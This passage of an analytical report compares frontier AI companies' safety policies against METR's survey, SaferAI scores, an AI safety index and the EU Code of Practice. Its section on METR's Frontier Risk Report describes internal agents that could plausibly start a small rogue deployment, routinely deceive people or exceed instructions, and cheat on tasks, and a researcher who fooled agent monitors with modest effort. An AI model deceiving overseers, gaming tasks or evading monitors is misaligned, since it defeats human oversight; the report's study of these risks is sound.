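Google DeepMind's statement in the December edition is a single sentence about seeking to equip models with "appropriate" scaffolding. It compares the tested model with the systems people will probably build with it, which is also a weaker standard because those systems may not include a stolen copy without refusals. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added run-time computing to its list of techniques and tied the techniques to specific threats, but the passage still doesn't mention removing refusals.

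Google DeepMind argues that it can be less cautious when testing for automated AI research than when testing for misuse. Attackers may put much more effort into misusing a model than the company puts into testing it, but the company doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. It can therefore use its own research progress as evidence of how much its models help. The argument is sensible because the company's researchers already have strong reasons to get the most out of the models, but this evidence can warn the company only after progress has sped up.

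Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy no longer includes the "realistic attackers" text. The company now promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk and to publish what it finds, but names no minimum techniques. On a strict reading, the count for elicitation would fall from seven to six.

### What triggers a new test

A test result goes out of date when the developer improves the model or when people learn to use it better. Four companies gave numbers for when they would test again, according to METR's December edition:

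| Company | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | a fourfold rise in "effective compute", or six months of better fine-tuning and elicitation |
| Naver | three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold |
| Microsoft | several points during training and before release, then at least every six months |
| Magic | a score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark |

Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing, so a model trained with twice the computing and twice the efficiency counts as a fourfold rise. Anthropic compared each model with the last one that had received a full assessment, so a series of small improvements would eventually trigger another assessment. But the multiple that triggered it was the same however close the last assessed model had come to a capability threshold. If that model was just below the threshold, a twofold rise might be enough to cross it,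 yet no further testing was required unless the Responsible Scaling Officer asked for it.

Naver suggests using the amount of computing as an indicator of performance, which could miss progress from better methods. If Naver doubled its computing and tripled its efficiency, effective compute would rise sixfold, but the indicator would only double. The three-month limit would catch this eventually, but Naver describes the schedule as a goal, and the quoted passage applies it to loss of control, not to misuse such as help with weapons.

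Microsoft starts with a lighter check and examines a model in depth only if it shows frontier capabilities. That saves effort, but a small model specialised in biology might be dangerous without being near the frontier in general. Magic commits to adding a full set of danger tests once a model reaches a certain coding score, which is poor evidence about biological weapons, one of the threats its policy covers. Magic also checks the score at the end of a training run, so it may already have a dangerous model before it commits to adding the tests.

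G42 can take a shortcut by relying on other companies' work. If its model scores below an outside model on relevant public benchmarks, and an evaluation has found the outside model definitively below the threshold, G42 presumes its own model is safe too. Any mistake in that evaluation then carries over to G42's conclusion.

Testing models at fixed intervals looks slow by 2026 standards. OpenAI's models went from below High to High in AI self-improvement in the eleven weeks between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, a shorter period than even Naver's testing interval. OpenAI's 2025 framework instead ties testing to events. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release, internal agents that substantially advance the frontier, and significant changes such as letting customers fine-tune a model. It also covers minor updates that prove unexpectedly capable, but only if someone notices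 the increase in capability. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases.

Anthropic has dropped its trigger and now relies on its regular Risk Reports, which cover all its released models and some it uses only internally. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The triggers of Naver, Microsoft and Magic were current in December 2025 but may have changed since.

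Under the new arrangement, anyone can see if a report is late because reports are public, whereas outsiders could not directly see whether Anthropic tested a model on time. But "significantly" is much harder to check than "fourfold". An exact deadline can also expose small lapses. In 2024, when Anthropic's testing interval was three months, it admitted to finishing one round of evaluations three days late. It then extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

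Google DeepMind has narrowed the conditions for repeating a risk assessment. In 2025, it promised another assessment whenever a later version of a model had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. The April 2026 version of its policy requires one only if the company also believes that the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the model acceptable. The company may run lighter tests to help decide whether the full assessment is needed.

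### Five kinds of accountability

The table sorts the passages METR quotes under accountability into five kinds.

| Kind of accountability | Companies |
|---|---|
| Internal roles or bodies responsible for risk | all except Google DeepMind |
| A way for staff to report concerns, or protection if they do | Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI |
| Publication of test results or information about models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere |
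| Testing or advice by outsiders | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Magic |
| Outside review of whether the company follows its policy | Anthropic |

The count of twelve therefore combines something nearly every company has with something only one has. Google DeepMind received its mark for a passage saying that it aims to tell governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. In April 2026, the company added a short governance section in which it states that it has clearly allocated responsibilities, but it doesn't name any person or body.

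Company leaders usually keep the final decision, and none of the passages METR quotes gives an outsider a veto. At Amazon, senior leadership decides whether to launch, and at Meta a leadership team approves the release. Microsoft leaves the decision to the executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates, while Cohere's chief executive delegates it to the chief scientist. At Naver, the board or its risk committee decides. G42 has a governance board made up of its chief responsible AI officer, two other heads of department and its general counsel. Such a board may be less eager to launch than a chief executive, but its members still work for the company.

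**Staff reporting.** In 2025, Anthropic's staff could report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also ran the policy, which made the channel less useful for complaints about that officer. Under version 3.4, staff can choose among recipients, including an executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board also receives quarterly updates on all reports. Microsoft promises anonymity and protection from retaliation. xAI's passage is narrower. It concerns staff who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, so an ordinary breach of the policy might not qualify.

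OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its results and its reasons for releasing a model. Microsoft promises to share a model's risk classification, and Amazon promises to publish information about its safety evaluations at launch. Cohere's documentation is mainly for customers who want to use its models safely. OpenAI may redact or summarise what it publishes, and Microsoft will protect commercially sensitive information, so outsiders may not be able to reconstruct how the company decided to release a model.

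Most of the companies' promises to involve outsiders in testing have conditions. OpenAI will use outside testers if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and if suitable testing is available. Meta involves outside experts "where appropriate", and Magic's engineers may work with advisers. Anthropic made a firmer promise in version 2.2 of its policy. It would seek expert input while developing and carrying out its assessments, though it wouldn't necessarily let outsiders run the tests.

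**Outside review of compliance.** About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it has followed its policy's main procedures. The reviewer can find that a required report is missing or unapproved, but doesn't judge whether a report's conclusions are right. G42 also promises a yearly external review, but that review assesses whether its framework is adequate rather than whether the company follows it.

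In 2026, Anthropic introduced a deeper review, in which outsiders read a nearly unredacted Risk Report and publish their view of its reasoning. Anthropic must hold one only if the report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research and redactions in the public version prevent readers from judging the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request additional reviews and must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff.

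Outside review comes late in Anthropic's process. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and any resulting plans before the board and the trust receive it, and outside reviewers may get it up to a week after the board and the trust do. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. It says it will try to complete outside reviews before the board and the trust consider the report, but doesn't yet require this. An unfavourable review would probably arrive too late to affect the current decision, though it could embarrass the company or change its next one.

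Anthropic has also reduced one internal check. Since July 2026, it has had to share the fully unredacted report with at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. It cited the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth. Williams and Freund value the Risk Reports for their transparency but note that the reports still rely largely on the company's self-reporting.

### Who may change the policy

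All twelve companies expect to update their policies, but only some say who approves changes or how often they will review the policies. The table uses the December 2025 passages and, for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also the companies' own documents.

| Company | Who approves or reviews changes | How often the company reviews the policy | Record of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | the board, after consulting the trust | not stated | promises a changelog |
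| OpenAI | company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | at least yearly | includes a changelog in version 2 |
| Google DeepMind | unnamed governance bodies | at least yearly | lists changes in version 3.1 |
| Microsoft | the Chief Responsible AI Officer | every six months | publishes updates "where appropriate" |
| G42 | the executive leadership committee | yearly by outsiders, more often internally | not stated |
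| Amazon | not stated | at least yearly | not stated |
| Magic | the board, with outside advice | not stated | not stated |

Naver, Meta, Cohere, xAI and Nvidia promise or expect to update their policies, but in these passages they don't say who would approve the updates or how often they would happen. Unusually, Magic's provision mainly describes how the company could raise its coding threshold if evidence emerged that more capable models were safe. METR counts this as an updating provision, though its main effect would be to delay the tests.

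Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that it would update its framework at least once a year, but now promises only to review it. This is a weaker promise, because a review can end with no changes. OpenAI's 2025 framework always allowed a review without an update. OpenAI was still working on a rewrite sixteen months later, which is compatible with a yearly review.

Frequent updates can make a policy harder to follow. Anthropic published five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and a reader who wants to know what the company has promised must follow all of them. Its changelog helps with most versions. In the entry for version 2.0, Anthropic explains each change, including the move from three months to six. The changelog is least informative about the largest change, version 3.0, which removed the pause and replaced much of the policy. That entry has two sentences and a link to a separate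 explanation, and Anthropic lists no marked-up comparison for it, though it provides them for several smaller revisions.

Some provisions have moved out of companies' main safety policies into other documents. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, with sections on outside experts, responsibility for risk and the approval of changes, though it still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. Anthropic also deals with some legal duties in separate documents, so a survey of only the main policies may miss some of the companies' accountability provisions.

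### Outside testing in 2025 and 2026

Some companies have given outsiders more access than their policies require. OpenAI has outside experts evaluate its models, review its methods and try the models on real tasks in their fields. In 2025, for example, METR reviewed the methods OpenAI used to assess the risks of its gpt-oss models. METR also published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, or sections of them, between October 2025 and November 2026.

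Outside testing is uneven, however. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before release, but its list of publications includes no such evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical for cyberattacks. Other outsiders, including Irregular, did examine Astra, and OpenAI had said in August that it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test it. A company that chooses its testers for each release can get good advice, but the public can't count on the same test being run each time.

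Outsiders have also begun to work inside the companies. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October 2026, METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research. The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a programme in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce assess the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, among other things.

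The independence of such assessors depends partly on who funds them. METR takes no funding from AI companies and raised around $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. An AI company can't threaten that income directly, but it could decline to take part in the next assessment.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's most ambitious assessment, published in May 2026, looked at AI agents that companies were using internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used those models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which it wrote for its supporters, the assessment asked three questions:

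1. What could the agents do?
2. Would they attempt something harmful?
3. Would the companies' monitoring and safeguards stop them?

All three concerned whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they would run autonomously without any person's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one. But they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected larger and more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

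METR judged the agents' abilities from benchmarks, open-ended challenges and evidence from the companies. Agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the job or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

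Testers trying to elicit a model's best performance must also check how it got its score, or they may overstate its ability. Some runs on long tasks appeared successful only because the agent had cheated.

The evidence on monitoring shows most clearly what access adds. The researcher at Anthropic took the place of an AI agent and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Someone reading only the company's documents would count those monitors as a safeguard whether or not they could be fooled. But Anthropic would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as it could monitor a model's written reasoning. METR therefore thought that current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat.

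That conclusion assumes that models must write out their reasoning when they work on hard tasks. METR could assess this because the companies shared information about how their models were built. It also received private reports of incidents. The policies include neither kind of information, and a model used only inside a company may not have a public system card.

METR argues that periodic assessments of a whole company suit the risk of misalignment better than assessments of one model at release, because agents may do harm while the company is still using them internally. Anthropic's move to regular Risk Reports has a similar rationale. However, METR's assessment covered only four companies, all of which had agreed to it, while the survey covered twelve and did not need their consent.

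## What other comparisons show about the quality of the policies

Others have also compared these policies and listed what a policy should contain, and several organisations have graded the policies. The grades are far lower than METR's counts would suggest.

### Other lists that lawmakers could have used

The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* appeared on 8 November 2024, ten weeks after METR's first edition. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and it describes the brief as a preliminary consensus among them. The Forum drew on the Seoul commitments, its members' policies and expert advice, and it refers readers to METR's survey for examples. The brief's five components (risk identification, thresholds, assessment, mitigation and governance) cover most of METR's elements.

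| METR's element | What the Forum's brief asks for |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | thresholds for ability or risk, with reasons for choosing them |
| Model weight security | an example of a mitigation |
| Deployment mitigations | measures for each threshold |
| Halting deployment, halting development | one commitment to pause either if the remaining risk is too high |
| Capability elicitation | not named, though companies should test abilities before mitigations |
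| Evaluation frequency | when and how often, for instance at every two-, four- or sixfold rise in capability |
| Accountability | internal and external oversight "as appropriate" |
| Updating the policy | a process, with any events that trigger an update |

The Forum also wants companies to disclose, as appropriate, how outside experts or their home governments contributed to the thresholds. METR has no heading for this. The Forum lists fewer dangers than METR, naming only CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. It says there is no broad consensus yet on others, such as increasingly autonomous systems.

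In December 2024 the Carnegie Endowment published Holden Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. A tripwire capability is much the same as a capability threshold. METR includes the paper among its resources as a summary of thresholds, safety and security mitigations, and evaluations, which are the technical subjects on METR's list of common elements.

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) cites METR's survey for the term "frontier safety policies". Pistillo, who works at the testing organisation Apollo Research, sorts other researchers' criticisms into three groups rather than listing common elements: the policies should be more specific, broader and easier to verify. He proposes two changes. First, companies would replace their differing thresholds with a standard list of "precursory capabilities", the component skills that lead up to a dangerous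 ability. For a biological weapon, one such skill might be working out why a laboratory procedure failed. Second, companies would commit to writing safety cases at set stages, and would revise their safeguards and policies in light of them.

All three documents came out before the EU published its code in July 2025 and California passed SB 53 later that year. The Forum and Pistillo both started from the same few policies and the Seoul commitments, and both cite METR. Headings like METR's in a law are therefore weak evidence that its drafters used the survey. A separate rule on elicitation would be slightly better evidence, because the Forum's brief lacks one, but drafters could have taken that directly from a company's policy.

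### Two systems of grades

According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), an Oxford comparison found that the policies increasingly share a structure but differ in terminology and detail. It also found that they generally don't refer to the wider literature on risk management. SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, assessed the policies against that literature.

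In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider".

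The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, then two more checked everything for consistency. SaferAI published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. It also disclosed that it had helped to write G42's policy, which came third.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The four indicators in the safety frameworks area are SaferAI's four groups, so the two assessments aren't fully independent. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, recruited seven outside experts. Each graded the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades. It keeps individual grades confidential,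 so readers can't trace a grade to a passage as they can with SaferAI's scores.

The table shows both sets of ratings beside METR's marks. SaferAI scored the versions in place before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and has since updated its online ratings. The institute used evidence up to 3 June 2026. A dash means the index doesn't cover the company.

| Company | METR's marks, December 2025 | SaferAI's score | Future of Life Institute's grade for frameworks |
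|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | – |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | – |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | – |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% | – |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | – |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | – |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | – |

The companies rank in much the same order by METR's marks as by SaferAI's scores, with a rank correlation of about 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). The number of marks is therefore some indication of how thorough a policy is. But it doesn't distinguish among the six companies with nine marks each, whose SaferAI scores range from 18% to 34%, and Magic scored lower than two companies with fewer marks.

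Policies that receive the same mark from METR can still differ widely. METR credits both Amazon and xAI with model weight security. SaferAI gave Amazon 74% for the security measures it describes and gave xAI 0%, because xAI says only that it has implemented appropriate standards.

Letter grades also have limitations. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, one step below xAI, without having published a policy. Reviewers gave them some credit for their safety teams and for signing general commitments. DeepSeek and Mistral, which also have no published policy, each received an F.

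The index covers a second framework that Meta published in April 2026. It also dates version 1.1 of Meta's first framework to July 2025, after METR published the first of its two tables and before it published the second. Meta may therefore have gained its mark for evaluation frequency because it revised the framework, rather than because METR read the old text differently.

### Google DeepMind's nine marks and its 20%

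METR and SaferAI both assessed version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy. METR found all nine elements in it, while SaferAI gave it 22% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 27% for treating them and 12% for governance. The scores below are SaferAI's for the criteria closest to six of METR's nine elements.

| METR's mark | SaferAI's nearest criterion | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | thresholds described in words | 25% |
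| Model weight security | a stated security goal | 75% |
| Deployment mitigations | safeguards against misuse | 40% |
| Halting deployment, halting development | a clear policy to stop if safeguards fall short | 25% or less |
| Accountability | internal audit | 10% |
| | outside audit | 10% |

Partial credit explains some of the gap. Most of the dangers Google DeepMind covered had only one threshold, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had tiers that triggered different responses. Google DeepMind's security goals scored well because it used RAND's levels and explained why each threshold needed its level.

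The other part of the gap comes from subjects that METR doesn't list. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 0% for having an executive in charge of risk, a management committee on risk, and a central team to coordinate the work. It gave at most 10% for a process to find dangers that nobody has listed yet.

Google DeepMind also lost points by making its policy less specific. One research threshold in version 2.0 included the example of doubling the pace of AI progress from its 2020–2024 rate. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Version 2.0 also named three internal councils that could be responsible for decisions, but version 3.0 replaces them with an "appropriate governance function". None of these changes affected METR's marks.

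Even so, the 20% score doesn't measure how safely the company works, because SaferAI looked only at the policy and not at system cards or research. SaferAI also concedes that its criteria test whether a policy describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could therefore score well on thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model.

The companies' order can also change with the criteria. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the institute's reviewers put Meta a step behind. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers companies' wider safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

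### Vague thresholds and missing limits on risk

The most common complaint is that two careful readers of a threshold could disagree about whether a model had reached it. Pistillo cites the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" from OpenAI's first framework as an example. In 2023, the British government recommended that thresholds be testable enough for observers with the same information to agree.

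Few policies meet that standard. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds. No company scored more than 10% for a numerical standard that its safeguards must meet, such as a limit of 1% on successful jailbreaks.

Companies publish some of the missing detail outside their main policies. OpenAI's system cards give cutoff scores for its biology tests. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework has two thresholds for cyberattacks, which its main policy lacks. SaferAI left out both kinds of document, so its scores understate how much detail the companies have published. However, a cutoff in a system card is a weaker promise than one in the policy would be.

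A related criticism is that no company states how much risk it will accept. SaferAI's example of such a limit is a less than 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. Companies specify at most the severity of the damage, not its probability.

The figures that policies give for severe harm vary widely. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's policy covers a "non-trivial" risk of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's compliance framework starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, close to the figures in state law, while its main policy reserves "catastrophic" for much worse harm. Google DeepMind gives no figures or detailed description.

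These definitions don't include a probability, so they leave the acceptable level of risk mostly undefined. Suppose two companies use OpenAI's definition, but one accepts a 1% chance of severe harm each year and the other accepts 0.001%. The first accepts a thousand times as much risk, yet their policies could be identical.

Companies can fairly reply that nobody can estimate such probabilities well for events that have never happened. The Frontier Model Forum lets companies base thresholds on likelihood or severity but calls this an area of active research. A made-up number would look more precise than it is. But companies accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, whether or not they write it down. A rough figure would at least let outsiders see whether a company later accepted more risk.

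### Promises that outsiders can't check

METR and one of the critics whom Pistillo cites reached different but defensible conclusions about how the same policies handle updating. In 2024 METR listed updating as an element of all three policies it surveyed, because it accepted a stated intention to update. The critic wanted a procedure and complained that the policies had no clear mechanism for regular updates.

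Outsiders also have few ways to find out whether companies keep their promises. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for internal audits, and all twelve scored 0% for promising not to interfere with what outside testers report. In the 2026 index, reviewers complained that neither Google DeepMind nor xAI has a clear decision-maker or an audit.

A company can drop a commitment before anyone can test it. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. On cyberattack tests, the model exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft policy, and the final version, published in August, left those thresholds out. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. METR marked capability thresholds as present in both the draft and the final policy.

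The institute asked its reviewers to read passages from each company's policy next to provisions of the Code of Practice and of laws in California, New York and Illinois, all printed in its grading sheets. Reviewers used the provisions as background rather than as grading criteria, so a B- doesn't mean that a company complies with any of them. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), concluded more bluntly that companies' practices fell below the code's standard.

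### The case for the early policies

SaferAI compares the policies with the practices of industries that have managed deadly risks for decades. It calls this benchmark aspirational and accepts that low scores may be natural in so young a field. It also distinguishes between two uses of a policy. One is to guide a company that is still learning to manage a new risk. Such a company needs room to change its mind, and strict rules can distort its judgement. The other is to let a regulator hold the company to its commitments, which requires strict rules. SaferAI thinks the current policies suit the first use better.

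Early policies can be defended as versions meant to be revised only if the revisions improve them, and so far the record is mixed. In 2026, reviewers credited Google DeepMind with covering more dangers and addressing the use of models inside the company, and Meta with giving more detail on how it identifies threats. But they found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. OpenAI's first framework set up a workstream to look for new kinds of risk, since its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive". SaferAI found nothing comparable in the current policies.

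METR hopes that collecting the policies will lead to more "dialogue, comparison, and critique", and this part of the defence is more convincing. SaferAI calculated that a company adopting every best practice would score 54%, which was possible only because the policies cover enough of the same topics to compare. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five developers that SaferAI considers the frontier. Nvidia did best on emergency planning, with regular safety drills, and only G42 had a formal management committee on risk. METR's table has no row for either practice.

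The 54% does not prove that any one company could do all this. SaferAI notes that companies further from the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish, because they face less pressure to carry them out. Nvidia's drills, for example, are little burden if its models never come near a dangerous threshold.

Neither METR's marks nor SaferAI's scores show whether companies follow their policies. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on measures that help people identify AI-generated content, such as watermarking, and worst on securing model weights, an element METR finds in eleven of the twelve policies.

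## Did the EU code of practice draw on the survey?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models pose "systemic risk". In practice these are models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which included every frontier model in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The Act states the duties in a few lines, and the Code of Practice describes in detail how a company can meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it helps a signatory show that it complies with the Act but isn't conclusive evidence.

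The Code covers much of the same ground as METR's survey. If the survey influenced it, three things should be true:

1. The survey came out before the drafters wrote the matching text.
2. The two texts match, preferably in details that the drafters would have been unlikely to find elsewhere.
3. A documented route connects them, such as a citation, a drafter's statement or a person who worked on both.

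The company policies need to be tested separately as a possible source, because METR's survey quotes them at length. Anything the drafters took from Anthropic's policy may also appear in the survey, even if no drafter read the survey.

### The drafting timetable

METR dates the first edition of its survey to 29 August 2024, four weeks after the AI Act came into force. A public consultation on the Code closed in September. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European AI Office, which oversees these rules, held an opening meeting with nearly 1,000 participants on 30 September. The companies that would have to follow the Code had their own workshop on 23 October.

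The AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Three working groups, each with a chair and two vice-chairs, wrote the safety chapter. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake governance. The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, as announced in the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). The second followed on 19 December. CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates the third to 11 March 2025, and the final text came out in July.

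The survey first appeared eleven weeks before the first draft, but only the two 2024 editions, which covered three companies, were available while the experts wrote the first three drafts. METR published the edition with the presence table on 26 March 2025, fifteen days after the third draft and four days before the deadline for comments on it. That edition's counts could have influenced only the final round of drafting. The first draft had already required each company to write a safety framework.

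### The nine elements beside the Code

In the December 2025 edition, METR printed passages from the Code under each of the survey's nine elements and labelled them "relevant regulatory guidance". METR did not claim that the Code's drafters had used the survey. The table summarises the passages.

| METR's element | What signatories to the Code must do |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one it hasn't reached |
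| Model weight security | keep the risks from theft and unauthorised release acceptable |
| Deployment mitigations | use safeguards that withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and retraining |
| Halting deployment, halting development | proceed only if the risks are acceptable |
| Capability elicitation | use state-of-the-art techniques to avoid underestimating the model |
| Evaluation frequency | run light tests at chosen trigger points and a full assessment before release; usually update reports on their most capable models every six months |
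| Accountability | assign responsibility for risk at every level of the company |
| Updating the policy | assess the framework at least yearly, and keep a changelog |

Every element in METR's survey has a counterpart in the EU Code of Practice, but some match more closely than others. METR quotes the same passage for halting deployment and halting development, and leaves out the specific steps that follow, which include withdrawing or recalling a model. For accountability, METR quotes the Code's rules on responsibility and risk culture but not its requirements for outside testing, which fit METR's definition of accountability at least as well.

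Elicitation is one of the better matches between METR's survey and the Code. METR has a heading for it and the Code has an appendix section, while the Frontier Model Forum's brief has no separate rule on it. The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires testers to at least match what attackers could get out of a model, and to match the tools and software that people are likely to use with it. The first requirement resembles Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies and the second resembles Google DeepMind's, so the drafters could have combined the companies' approaches without using METR's survey.

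Similar headings are weak evidence that the EU code drew on METR's work. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes a suggested outline for a company's framework, with five parts: risk tiers, risk assessment, safeguards, decisions on development and deployment, and governance. These match the five components METR proposed in 2023 (limits, evaluation, protections, response and accountability). But they also resemble the five components the Frontier Model Forum published six weeks before the draft, and most of them seem necessary to any sensible framework.

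Under the second draft, companies were to assess a model during training at milestones such as "every two- to four-fold increase in effective compute", and at least every six months once it was in use. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 used the same measure, with a fourfold trigger and a six-month interval. The drafters seem to have drawn on company practice here, which could have reached them through the policy itself, METR's November edition or the Forum, whose brief also mentions twofold and fourfold rises. The final Code keeps a six-month interval for reports on the most capable models, but it drops the compute milestones, which were the most specific match, and lets signatories choose their own trigger points for testing.

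The Code's list of dangers doesn't appear to come from the survey. The Code requires every signatory to assess four "specified systemic risks": CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. METR's 2024 editions listed biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research as the shared threats. The Code places the last two within loss of control and adds manipulation, which METR didn't count as shared. The Code's list is closer to the one in OpenAI's first framework, which tracked CBRN weapons, cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy.

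Even that resemblance may be a coincidence. The second draft had a fifth risk, large-scale illegal discrimination. The drafters said they had chosen the risks by considering whether major international texts recognised a risk, whether a model's developer could assess it, and whether existing work by companies or scientists had shown that such an assessment was possible.

### Where the Code goes beyond common practice

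The Code is much stricter than what most companies were doing when it was drafted, so the drafters did not just write down common practice. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter as a minimum standard that goes "far beyond current industry practices".

Many companies word their thresholds vaguely, but the Code requires measurable risk tiers for each of the four specified risks. Signatories must also leave a safety margin in case weak elicitation understates the model's capabilities, the model later improves or safeguards fail. The Code doesn't prescribe a number or a test, so a company could still choose a lenient measure, but it must justify the choice to the AI Office.

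Under the code, a company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. It can give a range or a probability distribution, and it can use forecasts made jointly with other companies. The second draft had broader requirements, including estimates for every tier not yet reached and intermediate signs to watch for. METR's survey has no heading for forecasts, so a company marked under all nine headings might not make any.

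The EU code of practice requires signatories to give the AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. Signatories must also submit a report on each model by the time they release it, with redactions only where national security law requires them. If the Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report and take up to 15 more business days to submit the full one. Google DeepMind's policy, by contrast, only states an aim to inform governments about serious risks.

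The public gets much less information than the regulator. The Code requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it lets them remove commercially sensitive information. A company that keeps a voluntary promise to publish its test results might therefore tell the public more than the Code requires.

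The Code requires every signatory to assess manipulation, but only Google DeepMind and Nvidia cover it in METR's December table. Eight of the twelve policies cover at least one danger that falls under the Code's definition of loss of control, such as automated AI research or misalignment. Google DeepMind is the only company in the table that covers all four risks the Code specifies, and it added manipulation in September 2025, after the Code came out.

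The Code is also stricter on several subjects for which METR gives companies a mark:

- A company's security goal must cover insiders, including senior researchers and AI models that might copy themselves out. It must also cover outside attackers equivalent to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Most of the policies don't commit to stopping even criminal groups.
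- Qualified outsiders must evaluate a model unless it is similar to one already judged safe, or the company has searched for evaluators and found none.
- A company may not retaliate against independent testers who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. SaferAI found no such promise in any of the twelve policies.

The Code's rule on halting has no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful. But the company still decides what level of risk is acceptable, so a lenient definition could leave the rule with almost no effect. The AI Office would see the company's justification, which is more scrutiny than any of the voluntary policies provide.

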